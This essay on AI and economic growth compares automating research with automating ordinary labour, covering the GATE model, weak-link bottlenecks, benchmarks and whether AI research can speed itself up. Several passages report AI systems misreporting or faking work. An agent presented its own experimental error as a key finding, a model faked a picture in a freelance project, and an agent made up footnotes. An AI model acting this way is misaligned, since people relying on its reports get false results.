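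Jones's equation gives a better idea of what a surge in research could do. Suppose productivity is growing by 1% a year and research effort suddenly rises tenfold, with β at 3 and no duplicated work. Growth jumps to 10%, but ideas then get harder to find so quickly that half of the extra growth is gone after about three years. In the long run, income per person ends up about 2.2 times as high as it would have been without the surge. That enormous gain couldn't be predicted from the fact that research explained 20% or even 50% of slow growth in the past, but it would happen only once. To keep growth at 10%, research effort would have to keep rising by about 30% a year, compared with roughly 3% in Jones's accounting.

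The calculation is generous in some respects. It ignores delays, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens find clear effects on productivity only 8 to 15 years after a change in funding. In a follow-up, *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), they estimate that the increases in research funding authorised under the CHIPS and Science Act would raise American productivity by only 0.2 to 0.4% after seven years or more. AI might shorten the thinking but not necessarily clinical trials or factory construction. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains have to wait until AI can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back, including deciding which hypothesis to test.

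The calculation may be too pessimistic in another respect, because it treats the increase in research effort as a single event. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that automated research can offset diminishing returns through technological and economic feedback loops. The postwar record is a poor guide to the strength of these loops, because all the researchers in that period were human.

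## Estimating what automating ordinary work would add

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of American output with respect to labour at about 0.6, roughly labour's share of national income. In a competitive market, employers pay each worker about what the last person hired adds to output, so if wages take up 60% of income, 1% more labour should raise output by about 0.6%.

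Effective labour in this calculation is the total of human work and the AI work that can replace it. AI adds to this total task by task. An accountant's job includes entering figures, checking them and advising clients, and an AI system that can enter figures adds to the labour available for that task, as newly hired clerks would. Doubling effective labour would mean adding AI systems that do as much work as the whole human workforce does now.

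### Doubling labour and doubling research

Labour has an elasticity of 0.6, so doubling it while capital stays the same multiplies output by 2^0.6, a gain of about 52%.

Erdil and Barnett think the elasticity for labour is probably about five times the elasticity for research, which makes the research elasticity 0.12. They also mention a higher research elasticity of 0.3, which follows from the 2020 study by Bloom and his co-authors if research causes all growth in total factor productivity. In that study's equation, doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/β). With λ at 1 and β at about 3, the exponent is about a third.

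| What doubles | Elasticity | Gain in output with capital unchanged | Gain once capital has grown in proportion | When the gain arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective labour | 0.6 | 52% | 100% | At once, then over years as capital adjusts |
| Research, lower figure | 0.12 | 9% | 15% | Over decades |
| Research, higher figure | 0.3 | 23% | 41% | Over decades |

New AI workers add to output as soon as they start work, whereas doubling research raises output gradually, by adding to the flow of new ideas. Suppose productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year and firms use every discovery immediately. At an elasticity of 0.3, doubling research would raise output by about 1% after one year and 8% after ten, and reaching half of the full gain of 23% would take about 17 years.

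### Where the next AI worker would add most

Erdil and Barnett add that the United States spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. They argue that automating whatever the economy spends the most on would produce the most value.

This is a good guide to the size of the market, but it weakens Erdil and Barnett's case in another way. Doubling ordinary labour takes about 20 times as much additional labour as doubling research labour, but ordinary labour's elasticity is only five times as large. A dollar of research labour therefore adds about four times as much in the long run as a dollar of ordinary labour, or ten times as much if the research elasticity is 0.3. These multiples are too high, because research budgets also pay for laboratories and equipment, and because the benefits come late. Still, on their own figures, the next AI worker might do more good in research.

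That advantage shrinks as more AI workers move into research. A country would maximise long-run output by dividing its labour in proportion to the two elasticities. One worker in six would do research if the research elasticity is 0.12, and one in three if it is 0.3. Today, research gets about one labour dollar in 21. So most AI workers would still do ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett expect, but the share in research would be several times larger than it is now.

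Firms are unlikely to divide their AI workers this way. If research adds four times as much per dollar as ordinary work, a firm that keeps less than a quarter of research's benefit will earn more by putting its AI workers into ordinary jobs. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2%. Erdil and Barnett conclude that for the foreseeable future AI companies will earn more from systems that browse the internet and operate office software than from brilliant reasoners that assist biologists.

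The argument applies less to governments, which pay for research because others benefit from it. It also applies less to an AI company using its systems to build its next model. The company can keep the new methods secret for a time and sell the improved model, so it probably gets more of the benefit than innovators usually do.

### Workers that factories can make

A single doubling of labour would be a large one-time gain. The larger claims about growth come from repeating it.

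If an economy doubles its machines while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only about 32%, and each further doubling of output requires a bigger increase in machines than the last. AI workers remove this limit because, as Erdil and Besiroglu argued, the economy can accumulate them through investment, as it does machines. Each doubling of output then funds twice as much investment, so the next doubling takes no longer than the last, and growth no longer depends on the birth rate.

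Growth speeds up if methods also improve as the economy grows. If each doubling of machines and workers improves methods enough to add another 9% to output, the next doubling takes about 8% less time. Erdil and Barnett's forecast of roughly tenfold faster growth relies on such improvements, which they expect to come mostly from sources other than formal research, such as learning on the job. Whether growth would become explosive depends on the combined returns in production and research.

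Accumulating capital produces fast growth only if AI workers are cheap. The growth rate of capital is the share of output invested, multiplied by output per dollar of capital, minus depreciation. Jones and Tonetti use American values of 20%, $0.40 and 5%, which give 3% a year. To reach 30% at the same investment rate and depreciation, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 of output a year. A $40,000 server would meet that requirement if it did $70,000 worth of work a year. If the country invested half its output, $0.70 per dollar would be enough. Chips become obsolete faster than buildings, so the real requirement is probably higher.

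### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns this economic feedback loop into a simulation that users can run with their own assumptions. It works in four steps:

1. Investment pays for chips, chip factories, data centres, and research on hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Part of the effective compute goes into training AI systems, which widens the range of tasks they can do. The rest runs the finished systems, which determines how many "digital workers" are available for each task.
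3. Digital workers, people and capital produce output. Users can also include an input that nobody can make more of, such as land.
4. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption and investment so as to maximise the present value of consumption over time. More investment leads back to the first step.

In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI?*, Erdil said that GATE grew out of Davidson's earlier model, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute might automate another 10 or 20% of tasks. Davidson's model used fixed rules for investment, which could look unreasonable when users entered extreme values, and GATE replaced those rules with a planner.

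GATE assumes by default that full automation, meaning automation of every task that would otherwise hold back output, requires about 10^36 effective FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Erdil said that with that assumption, the model reaches full automation in 10 to 15 years, with considerable economic effects after only three or four.

The result depends heavily on the amount of computation required. Erdil thinks it could be as high as about 10^40, but probably not much higher, judging from rough estimates of the computation that went into the evolution of the human brain. Three other assumptions also have large effects:

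- how much faster technology improves when research effort doubles, and how quickly ideas get harder to find
- how much output rises when AI can do only some of the tasks, since this determines how much is available to reinvest
- how long it takes to build chip factories and power plants, however much one spends

Erdil said that GATE is useful mainly for showing people what their separate beliefs imply together, and that it is not meant to make predictions. Someone might hold moderate-sounding views on software progress, chip production and investment without noticing that, combined, they imply very rapid automation.

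GATE's default timeline may be too fast. Its planner foresees the benefits of AI and invests accordingly, whereas real investors are unsure whether full automation is possible. Two optional parts of GATE represent this uncertainty and the tendency to invest too little in research whose benefits go to others, but no part represents data shortages. However, GATE also leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, and including it would make growth faster.

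GATE also supports the deployment-centred view less strongly than one might expect. Erdil said that it uses the same production function for ideas as for the rest of the economy, so research and ordinary work become automated together. The model therefore can't show which contributes more. It also relies on software research. In the interview, Erdil put progress in language-model software at around threefold a year and said that removing it would have the same effect as greatly increasing the computation required. Ten years at that rate would compound to a factor of about 59,000.

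### Acemoglu's estimate

Economists who start from what AI can already do get much lower estimates. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise annual total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points over the next decade.

The method multiplies the share of work that AI could profitably do by the saving on that work. With invented numbers, if AI makes 5% of all work 15% cheaper, the total gain is 0.75%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) says Acemoglu's estimate is low because AI can profitably take over only a limited share of tasks, and because studies of cost savings mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI. Acemoglu expected AI to do less well on complex work.

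Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of these choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, at least seven times as much. Both estimates depend on what AI could do in 2024 and what it cost. They are now mainly of historical interest, and neither was meant to cover a case where AI could do most jobs.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* used a growth model that also accounts for how cheap AI is and how well automated tasks can replace others. It forecast that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end.

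### Weak links

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will progress, so better AI would not by itself resolve the disagreement.

The main reason to expect small effects even from very capable AI is that weak links, the steps AI doesn't speed up, limit total output. Even if a machine mixes dough instantly, a bakery still has to wait for its ovens. Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which calculations to do.

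Spending on computers shows the same pattern. In the talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) noted that the share of American output spent on computers fell from about 3% to 2% over 25 years, although computers spread everywhere. Their price fell faster than their number rose, and spending shifted to things that were still scarce.

How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. An elasticity of 0.5 works like a journey made in stages. If one stage takes a third of the travel time and becomes instantaneous, the journey takes two thirds as long, and a driver can make 1.5 times as many trips.

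For any elasticity of substitution σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens when machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Share of the economy with infinitely productive machines | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
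| One third (office and other cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Two thirds | 1.6 times | 3 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 1% richer, and unlimited cognitive labour less than 20% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a similar example from the published version of Jones's essay. In that example, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, but the gain is only 19%, which corresponds to a σ of 0.2.

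The right value is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, and Erdil and Barnett cite 0.7 for American manufacturing. Neither figure measures substitution between tasks, which the table requires.

The calculation also keeps everything else in the economy unchanged, so office workers whose jobs AI has taken over then produce nothing. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already doing them, labour in those jobs would double and output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, even at a σ of 0.3. GATE lets users choose whether displaced workers find other work or leave the workforce.

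Weak links also reduce the 52% gain from doubling labour, because that figure assumes a σ of 1 between labour and capital. If σ is 0.5, the gain is 43%, and a tenfold increase in labour would raise output by about 120% rather than 300%. But a shortage of capital is temporary, because the economy can build more. Tasks that only people can do limit output for longer, because the supply of people grows slowly.

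This supports the deployment-centred view in one respect, because it means AI has to spread across most of the economy before the gains become large. Jones and Tonetti find the same in their history of American automation. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over more tasks, at least 87% of total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

That figure depends on how quickly tasks became automated, which was measured by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge when machines took them over. Halving the measured rate reduced the minimum gap between machines' and people's yearly improvement from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The finding is plausible, but the evidence for its exact size is weak.

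### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what would happen if automation continued. In their model, automation leads to more ideas, which improve machines and allow more automation. Weak links slow this loop until few human tasks are left.

In the first scenario, machines improve as they have across American business since 1950. In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. The results for the next 75 years are nearly the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

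In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in this scenario is faster, at 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

The difference between the two scenarios is more informative than either growth path. Princeton's summary of the January version reported that explosive growth would arrive after 75 years. In the scenario that uses the computer industry as the model for all machines, the delay is about half as long. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect a mixture. The computer-industry scenario already fails to match the present, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual rate.

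### Replies to the weak-links argument

Jones also emphasizes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. This is good evidence that a major technology need not raise the growth rate. But Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that growth sped up greatly earlier in history, so 120 steady years are not enough to rule out another increase. Also, none of those technologies could do nearly all human work.

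Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts most of the model but predicts that robots will match typical human workers at general labour around 2030. The value of σ would then hardly matter, because most of the remaining weak links would be things other than human labour, such as energy. The essay forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster scenario.

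The logic is sound, since Jones and Tonetti's own model produces an explosion once machines can do everything. The date is much less well supported, because it assumes that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing such work for at least several decades. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, so they can't show whether more general AI has changed the trend.

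In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) suggests several changes to the model, including adding digital workers as a separate stock that grows with investment in AI. This addition may matter less than it appears to, because machines in the model already replace people and accumulate through investment. Digital workers would make a difference if they could take over tasks that other machines can't, or if their number could grow much faster than that of other machines.

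Coey's point about the direction of research is stronger. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but real companies have a reason to aim their research at weak links, where improvements would be most valuable. If AI made research abundant, some of it could go into robots for the tasks that hold back output. The model also combines ideas about AI with all other ideas in a single stock, so it can't represent AI research that makes AI a better researcher. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

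## Working out whether research or ordinary jobs are automated first

Suppose AI could do all of a scientist's work by 2030 but most office work only by 2035. Automated researchers would have five years to change the world before most office work could be automated, and they could help build the AI that automated it. Erdil and Barnett expect ordinary jobs to be automated first.

### Sorting a scientist's tasks

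In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks and rates how important each task is to the job. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists and guessed which ones require only abstract reasoning, meaning linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. Writing a paper qualifies, but preparing a tissue sample doesn't.

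Six of the 14 tasks qualified: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, and two kinds of advisory work. Only one of the six is among the five most important tasks. The most important task, following safety procedures with toxic materials, did not qualify.

Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three categories: abstract reasoning, complex computer use, and work that requires physical presence. Again, much of the work fell outside abstract reasoning. They conclude that a complete artificial researcher would have to operate software, coordinate with people, manage long projects and handle equipment. By the time AI can do all that, they argue, it will already have taken over many routine jobs.

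The essay's comparison is incomplete because it doesn't apply the same test to ordinary jobs. A shop assistant stocks shelves and a nurse lifts patients, so both might score lower than the medical scientist's 43%. Physical work will delay the automation of laboratory science, but also of much of the rest of the economy. The argument is stronger for office jobs, which involve less physical work than laboratory science.

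Some of the labels are also debatable. Erdil and Barnett decided that planning studies takes more than abstract reasoning but that teaching laboratory procedures doesn't. If planning studies and investigating the causes of disease were relabeled as needing only abstract reasoning, the count would be eight of 14. Weighting the tasks by importance matters less, since it lowers the original share only from 43% to 40%.

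A yes-or-no label also leaves out partial automation. One of the 14 tasks combines developing new instruments with analysing data and presenting findings, and AI may be able to do the last two long before the first. A technician could also do the bench work on an AI system's instructions, which would speed up research without fully automating it. Biologists already use AI as an assistant. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, almost as many as for specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

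Computer use is also less of a barrier than it was in early 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. But this progress supports Erdil and Barnett's forecast at least as much as it weakens it, because office workers also use software all day.

### AI research needs no wet laboratory

Medical scientists are a poor model for AI researchers, who run their experiments as programs on chips and handle no tissue or toxic chemicals. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett's case therefore depends on the other skills they list, such as managing long projects and working with colleagues.

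O\*NET is too coarse to show whether research or ordinary jobs are automated first. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list of more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company, in six categories. One category covers watching training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the finished product available to customers. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI might take over one part much earlier than the other. It also tried to separate out decisions that depend on judgement, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

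Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person corrects and approves the result. At 5, people are hardly involved.

These ratings are subjective and describe a single date, June 2026, so they can't yet show how quickly AI is improving at the listed tasks. A higher average rating also doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Suppose a researcher divides the working day equally among sixty tasks. If AI fully automates fifty of them and doesn't help with the other ten, the average rating is 4.2 and research goes six times as fast. If AI instead reaches 4 on every task, and supervising it takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, the average is lower but research goes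 ten times as fast.

The list might also go out of date, because an AI system may not need to write memos for colleagues and may find ways of doing research that don't resemble human ones.

In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers about how they spend their time. The researchers said forming a hypothesis is quick and implementing it is slow, though both are crucial. Six of eight expected that an AI system able to solve a set of sample engineering problems would automate a substantial fraction of their hours. AI now does much of this engineering at the leading companies, so the remaining human work is increasingly judgement.

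### Why companies might start with themselves

One reason to expect AI research to be automated early is that AI researchers are very well paid. The first capable AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies will use them where they replace the most expensive people. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) observes that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, is already too expensive for many tasks.

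Failure is also more acceptable in research than in jobs such as surgery. A researcher with one brilliant idea in a hundred may be very successful, provided that someone can easily discard the other 99. That isn't always possible in AI research, because testing an idea takes computing power and a botched experiment can look like a discovery. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and Astra reported this as a key finding about the models.

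Light regulation also makes AI research easier to automate, since nobody needs a licence to train an AI system, whereas the law often requires a human doctor or lawyer. AI companies also know their own work better than other industries' work. They have years of code and experiment records to train on, and they can log what their researchers type.

Paleka (2025) adds an argument from opportunity cost in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*. If a company's engineers spend a year building AI for schools, they delay the automated researcher that could later build the same product faster. Paleka therefore thinks every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and for now has no reason to automate anything else except to earn or raise money.

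That exception is a big one, because AI companies need enormous sums for chips, and Erdil and Barnett expect most of the companies' revenue to come from ordinary work. The industry's early success with coding isn't good evidence of the motive Paleka describes either, since a company interested only in sales would also have started with programmers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) counts about 1.7 million American software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, against 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. That makes the programmers' wage bill roughly $226 billion and the writers' about $25 billion.

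The companies' own expertise seems a stronger reason, because it applies whatever their motives are. Paleka also points out that the companies don't have to automate the whole job. An AI system that turns instructions into code, runs experiments, looks for bugs and reports problems would shorten each cycle of research, even if it never came up with ideas itself. A test of whether AI can do research alone wouldn't measure this speedup.

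### Mathematics went early

AI began producing important mathematics research while it still failed at most freelance office work. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November and was also made with AI.

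Theoretical computer science changed just as quickly. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI produced a computer-checked proof that overturned a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input.

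These results count against the claim that ordinary jobs will be automated first, but they are consistent with the method Erdil and Barnett used to reach it. Nearly all of a mathematician's work is abstract reasoning, so their method would have ranked mathematics among the first occupations to be automated. They may have been wrong to treat research as a single category whose slowest parts determine when it is automated. Mathematics is not typical of research, however, because most scientists are not mathematicians and a proof needs no laboratory.

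Failed attempts also do unusually little harm in mathematics, because experts or software can check a proof. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried, but a payroll system that was right 9% of the time would do more harm than good. Some AI research shares mathematics' advantage, since engineers can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model faster.

Being good at mathematics doesn't make a model reliable elsewhere. *Fable Falls On Its Face* (2026) describes a simple question that a Google model answered correctly and Claude Fable got wrong, though Fable had recently resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The best model at mathematics may not even be the best at programming. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's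 capabilities index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### Freelance projects and office chores

The Remote Labor Index is the best test of how well AI does ordinary computer work. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, an AI agent receives the client's brief and files from a real freelance project, such as a floor plan, an advertisement or a web app. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

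The Decoder reports that the index includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index.

The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. This very rapid progress on work that has little to do with AI research is the strongest recent evidence for Erdil and Barnett's order.

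Part of the rise to 15.8% came from giving the agents better tools and more resources. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times as much as the other models. These changes make the index a better measure of what AI can do, but because of them the scores don't show how much the models themselves improved.

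With a budget of $150 per attempt and a success rate of 15.8%, a client might have to pay for six attempts on similar projects to get one acceptable result. That could cost up to $950, compared with the average project's value of $600. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same budget, the cost falls to about $360. The argument that AI will first replace only the best-paid people was therefore much stronger in July than in November.

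Someone also has to identify the acceptable results. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and detecting this required opening the 3D model. Still, AI has improved rapidly at freelance work, even though such work has no equivalent of a proof checker.

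Work inside a research organisation has been harder for AI models. In a test described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet. Hong and colleagues found the models better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments.

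The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that no model met the standard for employees. So Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41% of freelance projects but still couldn't replace Epoch AI's staff. Erdil and Barnett would predict this, but the comparison is rough. The two tests use different standards, and Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because AI could already do it, which lowers the score.

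Routine work isn't always easier to automate, though. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate three of his own tasks: rebuilding the website for the GATE model, writing an article, and copying a finished article into two publishing systems. The last was a tedious two-hour chore, and an AI agent made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI an even chance of being able to do it by mid-2028, later than his date for the website. AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox.

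### Robots

Automating laboratory science depends largely on robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with a 96% success rate. General language models have also begun to control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid.

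Packing car parts in a factory means repeating the same task thousands of times in the same place, while laboratory procedures change with the research question, and a mistake with a toxic sample is dangerous. Robots will therefore probably spread through warehouses and factories before they can run a biology laboratory unaided. This makes Erdil and Barnett's order look more plausible for the laboratory sciences than for AI research.

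### Narrow and broad capabilities

The model of AI progress introduced at the start uses a single quantity, capability, to represent both how well AI does research and how much it adds to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates the two. Narrow capability helps AI find better algorithms, and broad capability raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster with little effect on the economy.

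Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on the pass-through, meaning the elasticity of broad capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. The condition is

total elasticity of the research loop + change in pass-through > 1

where the change in pass-through is the elasticity of the pass-through itself with respect to efficiency.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, efficiency is growing by 10% a year and the pass-through is 0.5. Broad capability then grows by 5% a year. By the time efficiency has doubled, its growth rate has risen to 11.5% a year. But if the pass-through has an elasticity of −0.5, it has fallen to 0.35 by then, so broad capability grows by only 4.1% a year. AI research speeds up because its elasticity is above 1, but broad capability growth slows because the two elasticities sum to 0.7, which is below 1.

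The pass-through might fall because messy work needs data that better algorithms can't supply. There may be no large collection of examples of how to calm an angry customer or run a good meeting, and no quick way to grade an attempt. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely for narrow capabilities than for broad ones, and that it would be concentrated in tasks where results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics.

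The same division exists within AI research. AI should help more with making a finished model run faster, which engineers can measure immediately, than with designing a new architecture, which takes an expensive training run to test. Architecture design can then become a bottleneck that stalls progress until AI can improve it too.

Progress on narrow tasks could still help AI do other work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from a few examples during everyday use. Such a system could learn messy jobs the way people do. The jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that some of this progress is already carrying over to such work, or that companies have found other ways to train AI for it.

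### Steady change or a sudden jump

Paleka also expects AI research to be automated first, but for a different reason. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, "slow" means that automation arrives smoothly, not that it arrives late. Companies try so hard to automate AI research that each gain appears almost as soon as it is feasible, so researchers see steady progress. Teachers and novelists see little progress because hardly anyone is trying to automate their jobs. Once AI research is automated, the companies turn to the neglected jobs and automate them quickly. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models do much worse at such work than they could.

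Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden jumps in AI's ability to do ordinary work. They collected more than 17,000 worker evaluations of AI's performance on over 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. They call abrupt gains on a few tasks "crashing waves" and gradual gains on many tasks "rising tides", and they found little evidence of crashing waves. This is some evidence against the jump Paleka describes, but he places it after the automation of AI research, which was far from complete in March 2026. The study also leaves out tasks that aren't mainly text.

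Steady improvement can also look like a jump to the people whose jobs it affects. A client might set 20 requirements for a freelance project and reject the work if even one is missing. If AI meets each requirement 83% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes about 2.5% of such projects. At 96%, it completes about 44%. A moderate improvement in quality is therefore enough to produce a rise like the one on the Remote Labor Index, and a firm that rejected AI's work one year might accept much of it the next.

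If ordinary jobs lag because companies have neglected them, AI should improve quickly at a job like teaching once a company makes a serious effort. If they lag because good work is hard to recognise and data are scarce, a serious effort will face those same obstacles, and more artificial researchers will help only if they find a way round them. The freelance results fit the neglect explanation a little better, since AI improved rapidly at work that is expensive to check. Erdil and Barnett expect years of visible disruption before AI transforms research. If neglect is the main reason for the lag, there could be very few such years, or the disruption could come afterwards.

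## Testing whether AI research can accelerate itself on fixed hardware

An AI company might automate its own research before anyone automates most other jobs. Its data centre could then do decades of work while life outside hardly changes, but only if the research also speeds itself up without new chips. Eth and Davidson think this would probably happen, but Erdil and Barnett doubt it.

### The basic test

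Jones's equation for technology also works for AI software, with *A* now standing for algorithmic efficiency:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

While people do the research, effort *R* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, *R* depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

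growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times software doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. When it is above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than enough extra researchers for the next doubling.

The table shows one run with β below λ and one with β above it. In both, λ is 1, the first doubling takes 100 days, and each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

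| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 4th | 7th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 days | 71 days | 50 days | 35 days | 1.7 years |
| 0.8 | 100 days | 168 days | 283 days | 476 days | 6.7 years |

With returns of 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to about two and a half years. Returns below 1 rule out an explosion, but the gains can still be large. With returns of 0.8, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in under seven years, even though progress keeps slowing.

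### Estimates of the returns

If software and research effort have both grown steadily for years, dividing software's growth rate by that of research effort gives the returns to that effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this shortcut with more careful statistical methods. Erdil was measuring the loop a year before he and Barnett published their case against relying on it.

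The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and his co-authors converted its gains in playing strength since 2013 into savings in computing power, and measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4. A model fitted to the whole series, which allows for sudden jumps such as Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in 2020, gives only 0.83.

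For four other kinds of software, they had only one figure each for the long-run rate of improvement and used the number of research-paper authors as the input.

| Software | Returns to research | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
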